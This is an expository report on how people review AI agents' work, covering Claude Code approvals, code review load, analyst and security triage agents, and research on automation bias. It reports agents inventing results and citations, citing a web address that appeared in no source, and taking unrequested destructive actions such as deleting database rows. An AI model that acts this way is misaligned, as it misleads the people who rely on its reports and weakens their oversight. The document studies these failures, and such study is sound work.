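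In its manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before it takes certain actions, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic analysis of usage data. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (the work an agent does between one user message and the next), compared with about 5 percent for new users.

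People who give an agent more freedom also stop it more often. Someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt. Suppose one of the actions an agent takes to fix a bug is a mistake. A new user who approves each action can refuse that one. An experienced user who has switched off approval requests has to notice the mistake and press stop. Both correct the same error, but only the experienced user interrupts a run. Anthropic explains its figures in much this way, as a move from approving steps in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

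The higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users supervise better. They still let more than 90 percent of turns run uninterrupted, and it's unclear from the data whether they stopped the right ones. In addition, 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, rather than because of errors in its work. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

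Most correction seems to happen after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 percent of turns but pushed back after roughly 46 percent of their prompts. The developers interviewed likewise seldom watched an agent run but often sent its work back.

People also review some requests more closely than others. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to act, but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. The high approval rate is not necessarily a problem, since most actions are probably routine. Plans are also easier to judge because they come at a natural pause and describe the whole job. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that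 let it run practically any code without asking.

Anthropic has since handed most of these approvals to software. In auto mode, an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The company made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, partly because paid testers in an experiment had approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The auto-approval figures for new and experienced users therefore come from a setup that many developers no longer use.

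When an agent's actions are approved automatically, the developer works on the plan at the start and reviews the finished code at the end. At Nuro, an Anthropic customer, agents work overnight and engineers receive pull requests to review in the morning. Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which gives people or software more to review.

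### A company that set out to double its output

The best evidence on what happens to those reviews comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company that has several hundred engineers and sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

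The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after she started using AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. If one developer's output rose by 20 percent and her colleagues' rose by 7 percent, the method would attribute an increase of about 12 percent to AI, because 1.20 divided by 1.07 is about 1.12. Directly comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters had already been far more productive.

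Their preferred model has a term for starting to use AI and another for experience with it:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + 0.11 × (uses AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The 0.11 corresponds to a rise of about 12 percent when a developer adopts AI. At the level of use in April 2026, accumulated experience adds roughly 31 percent on top of that, for a total gain of 46 percent. The 31 percent is less certain, because more productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster.

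The company reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests that month, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Individual developers' use of AI accounts for a factor of about 1.5, according to He and colleagues. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, and might be due to better models, automated reviewers or changes unrelated to AI. The size of the individual effect is also uncertain. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

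The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have split their work into more pieces to meet the public target. They worked about one extra day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. AI users produced 44 percent more in repositories created since 2022 but only 12 percent more in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

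Reviewing did not speed up to match. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. Automated reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
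| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period. On the same scale, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 100, while the number with written comments from a person rose from about 39 to 65. People were doing more substantive reviewing, but it covered a much smaller share of pull requests.

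The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Many reviewers are therefore probably reading less closely, though some may read a good change closely and have nothing to add.

Reviewers seem to have been at least as strict with AI-written code as with other code. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging. Reviewers may have been applying some of the extra caution that developers described to Rahman and colleagues, but they couldn't apply it to everything.

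Other companies report the same shortage of reviewers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Forty-seven percent said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated code review and so has an interest in the result.

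### What flat revert rates show

Less checking might have let more bad code through, so He and colleagues looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests by the end of the study. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature.

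This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If agents had been writing code that broke quickly and obviously, developers would probably have had to undo more of it.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. The rate therefore misses undiscovered security flaws and bugs that developers fix with a new pull request. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the study could not distinguish fixes for old defects from fixes for new ones. Code that works but is hard to understand may take years to cause trouble. Many more safe changes can also keep the revert rate down while risky changes fail as often as before.

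The flat trend in reverts also doesn't settle whether people should stop reviewing code. Automated review spread while human comments became rarer, so the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. It's also possible that people never caught many of the defects that lead to reverts.

Revert rates would miss some of the value of review. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial technology startup, points out that review helps people understand code and share knowledge about it, which counting approvals does not capture. A team could keep its revert rate flat for a year while steadily losing track of how its software works. The company's target would have missed this too because, like Cigna's scorecards, it measured how much work got through rather than how carefully people reviewed it.

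Developers can merge more code without producing more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains in coding led to smaller gains in finished releases, which they attribute to human bottlenecks later in development. Across four app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use.

### Review in public projects

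Human review of agent-written code has become more common in public projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked agent-written pull requests merged by public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards 14 percent, about the same as for changes written by people. But at the company that doubled its output, the share without human review rose from 11 to 32 percent.

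Part of the difference may come from who counts as a reviewer. The company study counted only reviews by someone other than the author. In a public project, the records may list the agent as the author and the developer who gave it the task as the reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, whereas 21.5 percent of human-written ones had no independent review. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether researchers classify that developer as an author or a reviewer. If she is an author checking her own work, the improvement in coverage partly means that developers have started reading the code they asked for. These checks are worthwhile, but a second person would be more likely to notice that she had asked for the wrong thing.

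The share of agent-written code that counts as reviewed also depends on whether reviews by software are included. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. About 71 percent of the agent-written ones had some recorded review, slightly more than the human-written ones. But only agents had commented in 58 percent of those reviews, so a person had left a recorded review on only about 30 percent of all the agent-written pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues used a different sample and counted only merged changes, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

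About 26 percent of the comments people made on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes. A reviewer who once explained a problem to a colleague can now tell an agent to fix it, and then has to check the fix.

All these studies depend on records that are becoming less complete. Treude and Baltes point out that a developer may review a change thoroughly in a conversation with an agent and leave no comment on the pull request, so researchers count it as unreviewed. Some changes no longer pass through a pull request. Zed, a company that makes a code editor, turned off pull requests for one of its projects, and by mid-September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to it. Researchers can also overcount reviews, since a recorded approval does not prove that anyone read the code.

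## How analysts' work changes

Analysts use evidence to answer questions such as how much a company earned, what its shares are worth, or whether a strange login was an attack. AI agents now do much of the searching, calculating and writing, and the analyst has to decide whether to believe the answer. Few analyses have a pass-or-fail test like the ones developers can run on an agent's code.

### What agents produce and what analysts check

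Data and business analysts have long written their own queries, which are instructions for retrieving and combining database records. At OpenAI, a finance analyst once needed hours to compare revenue across regions and groups of customers, partly because the company has 70,000 datasets. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, the analyst now types a question into Slack and gets a chart in minutes. In *Inside our in-house data agent*, OpenAI says its analysts should focus on defining metrics and checking assumptions instead of debugging queries.

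Financial analysts use AI to gather material for forecasts and research reports. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examined reports that cited the data platform FactSet after it added AI tools. The analysts seemed to draw on more information, but the average relative accuracy of their forecasts fell. Forecasts that a machine made from the same reports did not get worse, which suggests that the material was useful but people found it hard to weigh. The link to AI is indirect because the study could not confirm that the analysts who cited FactSet had used its AI tools.

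Security analysts handle alerts, which software raises when it detects a possible attack. In triage, the analyst decides whether to close an alert as harmless or pass it on for deeper investigation. An agent can now search the logs, write up the evidence and propose a verdict. Google Cloud says its agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and does a typical 30-minute analysis in 60 seconds, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

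All three kinds of analyst have to check the same five things:

| | Revenue analysis | Earnings forecast | Security alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does "revenue" mean what the manager meant? | Is this the right company, period and measure? | Did the agent investigate the activity that raised the alert? |
| **Data** | Does the result include every relevant order once? | Are the accounts current, and do they contain one-off items? | Did the agent search the right computers and hours? |
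| **Method** | Would another reasonable calculation change the answer? | Which assumptions drive the result? | Did the agent treat an empty search as an all-clear? |
| **Sources** | Do the figures match the original records? | Do the cited filings contain these numbers? | Does every suspicious address appear in a log? |
| **Conclusion** | Does the evidence support the explanation as well as the number? | Does the recommendation take account of the bad news? | Does the verdict fit what is normal in this organisation? |

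Outside security, there is little evidence on how well analysts review agents' work. Employers, including Allianz, mostly report time saved rather than accuracy. For data and business analysts, the most informative studies test agents that work alone.

### A revenue analysis with correct arithmetic

Suppose the manager of a catering company asks an agent whether revenue rose in April. Every order costs $200, and the company keeps $100 when a customer cancels. The agent matches the table of orders with the table of deliveries and adds up what customers paid. Cancelled orders have no matching delivery, so the total leaves out the $100 the company kept from each one.

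| | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered orders | 960 | 900 | −6.25% |
| Cancelled orders | 40 | 200 | +400% |
| Revenue in the agent's report | $192,000 | $180,000 | −6.25% |
| Revenue including cancelled orders | $196,000 | $200,000 | +2.0% |

A company's revenue rose by 2 percent and its customers placed 10 percent more orders. Its real problem is that so many customers cancelled. An agent wrongly reports that revenue fell by about 6 percent, and adds a neat chart and a paragraph about weak demand.

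The agent added everything up correctly. No line of its query says to exclude cancelled orders, so an analyst who looks for such a line will not find one. Several other natural checks would also miss the problem:

| Check | Does it reveal the missing orders? |
|---|---|
| Add up the figures again | No. The total for delivered orders is correct. |
| Run the query again | No. It drops the same orders. |
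| Inspect a sample of orders from the result | No. Each of them is real and has the right price. |
| Ask a second agent | Only if it combines the tables differently or looks for missing orders. |
| Count the orders | Yes. The result contains 1,860 orders and the order system contains 2,100. |
| Compare the total with the accounts | Yes, if the accounts count cancellation charges as revenue. They would show $396,000 for the two months, against the agent's $372,000. |
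| Trace a sample of orders from the order system | Probably. A random sample of 20 has about a 91 percent chance of including a cancelled order. |

The successful checks compare the agent's result with a record the agent did not produce. They take little time, but the analyst has to know that the order system and the accounts exist and what they should contain.

The agent would be right to leave out cancelled orders if the manager wanted to know how much the company earned from food it delivered. The analyst therefore needs to settle what "revenue" means before checking the number.

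Real queries are much harder to inspect. OpenAI shows a query more than 180 lines long and admits that it is not easy to tell whether the query combines the right tables. The company says common mistakes, such as errors in combining tables, filtering records and handling missing values, "can silently invalidate results".

### Many defensible answers

An analysis depends on a series of choices, each of which competent people can disagree about, whereas a small insurance claim usually depends on a few facts that a reviewer can look up.

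Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and asked them to test six hypotheses about the market. On the hypothesis about how trading volume had changed, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 percent of the variation. Both measures are reasonable, but if a fund's price doubles while people trade half as many shares, volume in dollars stays the same and volume in shares falls by half. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points.

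Written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the agents' disagreement. It shrank sharply once the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but largely because they imitated those reports. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially if they have seen one another's work.

The person who gives the instructions can also influence the answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, and the analysts often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Those that were strongly encouraged to find support for a hypothesis supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told it was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible made much less difference. A reviewer who sees only the finished report cannot tell which instructions the agent received, so Bertran and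 colleagues want human analysts to disclose their prompts along with their code and data.

Some early runs in that study produced confident reports with entirely invented results. To catch these, the researchers had another AI system read the full record of each run, including the code and its output. That system rejected about a third of the runs. Such records are often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that code was public for 83 percent of them, but the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38 percent.

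Even with a full record of an agent's work, a reviewer may have to redo most of it. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about physics, warns that verifying an agent's complex analysis becomes as hard as writing it by hand. Mathematicians can use a program such as Lean to check a formal proof, but no program can check whether revenue was the right thing for an analysis to measure.

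Agents can make part of this job easier by trying the alternatives. The catering company's agent could report revenue with and without cancelled orders, and the manager would see that the answer depends on that choice. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published research, for tens of dollars per paper. In the ten studies they tested, the published text mostly did not mention the choices most likely to overturn the conclusion. People wrote those papers, so unreported choices are not new, but agents let a company produce far more analyses that contain them.

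### The 2023 consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on AI and analytical work. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

Some consultants developed a new product and planned its launch, which were tasks GPT-4 could do well. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work of about 40 percent higher quality than those without it. Other consultants received a business case that the researchers had chosen to be too hard for GPT-4. It required combining figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Without AI, 84.5 percent reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 percent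 in the two groups that had GPT-4.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that AI also made work on the business case faster and made the recommendations seem better. A manager who judged these recommendations by how well they read might have preferred the wrong ones.

The experiment is weak evidence of what AI can do now, since GPT-4 is several generations old. It also tested people working with a chatbot, whereas a reviewer receives an agent's finished work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of later evidence, found that AI had overtaken human experts on a broad range of well-defined tasks with checkable answers. People were still better at staying reliable over long tasks and at knowing how confident to be.

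Uneven performance remains a problem even as the average improves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a very good system can still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is unreliable.

### Deloitte Australia's government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. It contained references to works that do not exist and a made-up quotation attributed to a judge.

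Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when he came across a book supposedly written by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He told journalists, who contacted the department.

The legal references were also wrong. According to emails that DEWR released, a journalist pointed out that the report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. The report also misspelled the judge's name, and in three places it gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration case.

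Three days before the final report was due, a department official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems in the footnotes, mostly broken links. A check for broken links can't detect an invented book cited without a link. After the journalist asked questions, somebody checked the references one by one and marked several "Unable to find".

Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and said this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to AI tools only for analysing computer code, and complained that Deloitte had not told it that AI had caused the mistakes. It demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

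Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary but said its findings and recommendations had not changed. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

False references are among the easiest errors to find, since anyone can search a library catalogue for a book. They do not prove that the findings were wrong, but if nobody at Deloitte checked them, DEWR had reason to wonder how carefully anyone had checked the analysis. Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the later review, so the department still had to rely on the firm's own assessment of the findings.

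### Triage of security alerts

Many security teams that use AI still have a person review every verdict. The share was 57 percent in a 2026 survey cited in *Agentic SOC explained* by Vectra AI, which sells security software. In independent interviews with 25 practitioners, reported in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), most valued AI for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected it for core decisions such as detecting attacks.

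*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts in a university's security operations centre used an AI agent that investigates an alert and drafts the closing report. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at the centre and helped build the agent. Other analysts could choose to use it on real alerts. The study covers 108 alerts and six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of the alerts.

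The analysts used at least part of the agent's text in 91 percent of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67 percent and its recommendation in 69 percent. They often knew something the agent could not look up. For example, 15 alerts that the agent called uncertain were about a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed these alerts as harmless because they knew students at the university commonly ran such tools.

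Analysts hardly used the agent while it reported its searches only as text, because they could not tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the search. After the researchers added automatic screenshots of the original pages, analysts used the agent for nearly half of all alerts in the last four weeks. Screenshots let an analyst check a source in seconds, but they don't show whether the agent should have searched somewhere else. One analyst asked the agent where it had got a suspicious web address it named, and discovered that the address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result.

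Nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so it is unclear how often the analysts were right to overrule the agent. The analysts had also chosen which alerts to give it.

Missing evidence is harder to spot than invented evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five agent designs on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a simulated attack. Every design dismissed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. One design dismissed 98.6 percent of the attack alerts for which its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 percent of those for which at least one search returned a record. An analyst who reads "no suspicious activity found" therefore needs to know where the agent looked.

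Asking an agent to review its own verdict made the results worse. In one design, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In a later design, one agent proposed a verdict, another challenged it and a third decided, and dismissing an alert required stronger evidence. This cut missed attacks to 3.1 percent. All these designs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

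*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft experiment in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw verdicts from Microsoft's agent, including wrong ones that Bono had planted. When the agent wrongly labelled a malicious email harmless, 46 percent of these analysts missed the attack, compared with 17 percent of analysts who worked without the agent. When it wrongly labelled a harmless email malicious, they were not significantly more likely to make the same mistake. With the agent's verdicts, analysts correctly judged harmless emails 86 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent without them.

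Bono concludes that analysts should review only the emails that the agent flags as malicious, which is how Microsoft's product works. By his estimate, this would let them find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54 percent of the attacks that it had wrongly cleared, and nobody would catch those if the agent closed the emails itself. Reviewing only flagged emails may be worthwhile if the agent misses very few attacks. It missed none in the original set, but that set had only 11 malicious emails.

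Outside an experiment, it is hard to know how many attacks an agent misses. The software company Elastic says its triage agents' verdicts went from 60 to 92 percent correct after it gave them more context, such as instructions for each type of alert. At 60 percent, analysts had stopped reading the summaries. Now they can close a case by clicking a button that marks the AI as correct. Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the analyst's reason for closing the case, so a wrong verdict that an analyst accepts presumably raises the score. The agents also consult cases from the previous 30 days and are instructed to treat the analyst's decision as the truth, so if an analyst carelessly accepts a wrong verdict, the agents can use it as evidence in later cases.

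## Why reviewers approve wrong output

Some reviewers approve a wrong answer after barely looking at it, and others spend several minutes checking the wrong thing. Researchers have mostly studied the causes of over-reliance one at a time, but in an office several tend to occur together. An insurance adjuster may be in a hurry, used to an agent that is nearly always right, and reading a summary that gives no sign of the mistake.

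### Complacency after repeated success

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people who get used to automation become worse at noticing its failures. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to spot the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the steady routine were noticing far fewer of its failures than those with the changing one.

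Some of the steady routines often missed malfunctions, so people seem to relax around automation that behaves consistently, even if it isn't very good.

When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very well, whether or not the automated routine's reliability changed. Complacency therefore looks more like a way of dividing attention than like laziness. People with several tasks neglect the one that seems to need the least attention. An adjuster who answers the phone between summaries is in a similar position. One who only reviews may do better, although judging a claim takes more thought than watching a simulated gauge, and the job goes on for years.

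Experience gives reviewers limited protection against complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

People who use AI agents describe the same change in themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they checked a system's work at first and then, once it was doing well, decided, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Another had also relaxed their checking until an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

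### Automation bias

A complacent reviewer checks the machine's answer less, while a reviewer with automation bias may check it but still give it too much weight. Dzindolet and colleagues illustrate automation bias with the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. While descending towards Cali, the crew typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer, which listed the matching beacons. Out of habit, the crew selected the one at the top, which was at Bogotá, behind the aircraft. The computer began turning the aircraft towards it, and shortly afterwards the aircraft hit a mountain.

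Reviewers of an agent's work also see an answer before they form their own. Students in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues did too when they looked for camouflaged soldiers with a computer aid, and they relied on the aid too much regardless of its accuracy. The researchers had told them how accurate it was only near the start, so reminders during the task might have reduced their overreliance.

Microsoft's phishing experiment measures the effect more clearly because some analysts worked without the agent. Of those analysts, 17 percent missed the malicious email, compared with 46 percent when the agent wrongly cleared it. The agent's verdict therefore accounts for about 29 of those 46 percentage points, and the remaining analysts would probably have missed the attack anyway.

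According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, automation bias causes both omission errors, where people miss a problem that the system did not point out, and commission errors, where they act on its wrong advice. It affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. This suggests that a notice telling staff to check the AI's work is inadequate as an employer's main safeguard.

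The way agents write probably makes the bias worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. An agent can produce both even when its answer is wrong, as Deloitte's invented references showed.

### Errors that hardly ever happen

The better an agent is, the less practice its reviewer gets at finding mistakes. Suppose an agent is right 99.5 percent of the time and a reviewer checks 50 of its outputs a day. She will receive a wrong one about every four working days, with a 29 percent chance of receiving none in a five-day week. If she notices only one error in five, she will find about one a month. Unless somebody tells her about the others, she will think the agent is right 99.9 percent of the time. Each error she misses makes the agent look more reliable, so she has less reason to look for the next one.

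Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how well people catch a single rare danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what behaviour it measured, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

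The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check in auto mode, which blocked 89 percent of them. The published totals show how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If both had been able to block a command, adding the testers as a second line of defence would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

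Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. This fits research on vigilance, but fatigue explains only a small part of the result. Testers approved about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session, before the prompts could have worn most of them down. They may have learned to click through prompts long before the study. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

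Anthropic, which was arguing for its automated check, designed the study that showed the check to be better. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A developer who might lose a week's work would probably read more carefully, although the study can't show how much more. In other ways, the test should have been easier than real work, because the command was plainly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated. The comparison also leaves out safe commands that were wrongly blocked, so useless software that blocked every command would have got a perfect score by catching all 1,053 dangerous ones.

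Anthropic also has evidence from real projects, but it is harder to interpret. The company takes users' 97 percent approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many click without reading, but that figure alone doesn't prove it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who blocks only dangerous commands will approve 99.9 percent of all commands. Users reject 39 percent of plans, which is more revealing, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

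By June 2026, 62 percent of users had either used Claude Code's mode that skips permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These users did have something to lose. But an AI model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

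### Time pressure

The evidence on time pressure is less direct. None of these experiments compared reviewers who had a deadline with reviewers who had none, so the evidence comes mainly from what people say about themselves. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Another said that when very busy, they might not even notice. If that is common, hurried reviewers will tend to overestimate how well they checked.

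Heavy workloads may also lead reviewers to approve wrong output. Cigna's doctors signed denials in about a second each, and at the software company that doubled its output, approvals without comment rose about as fast as each reviewer's workload. In the flight simulator, people whose only task was monitoring noticed failures well, which suggests that competing tasks can make people miss failures even without a deadline.

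Time pressure also affects which checks people choose. A developer can see in seconds that an agent's tests have passed. Coming up with a test that the agent missed takes her several minutes and may not reveal a bug.

### Checks that cannot reveal the fault

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one function right, got one visibly wrong with a comment explaining the problem, and wrote one with a fault that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers call these undetected faults silent defects. Each function had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

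They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. (A 72nd case produced no usable result.) In 65 of the 71 cases, they made some check beyond the required one, so very few of the failures came from doing nothing:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
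| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds. If a member pays $50 and gets $50 back, the total should be zero, but this code gives $50. A test with a cancelled charge passes, because the code handles cancellations correctly. A participant could find the fault only by testing a refund or reading the relevant lines with refunds in mind.

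General checks are tempting because their results look like evidence. Getting the right answer when rerunning an example shows only that the code works on that example. When a participant asks the agent to check its own code, the agent gives a reassuring reply that may rest on the misunderstanding that caused the fault. The developers who treated passed tests as proof used the same kind of shortcut. One participant did better by noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, and the code failed a test of that requirement.

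Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the agent's code merged two classes in the same room if one started when the other ended, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed it. The overall rate of 39 percent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

People were poor judges of whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly when compared with their own usual ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but not the other rated themselves, on average, almost one point more thorough on the one they fixed.

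Programming skill seems to help people find faults in code more than experience with AI agents does. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes diagnosing and repairing the fault, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped participants find the defects they missed. When participants fixed a defect, they also spent more of their time not typing (62 percent compared with 43 percent), which is consistent with reading and thinking. A manager who measured effort by keyboard activity could easily mistake this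 for less effort.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. In the second round, participants fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks more often addressed what the task required. They were also better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it. One participant said the results suggested the questions might contain a trap, so some of the improvement may come from participants working out what the experiment was about.

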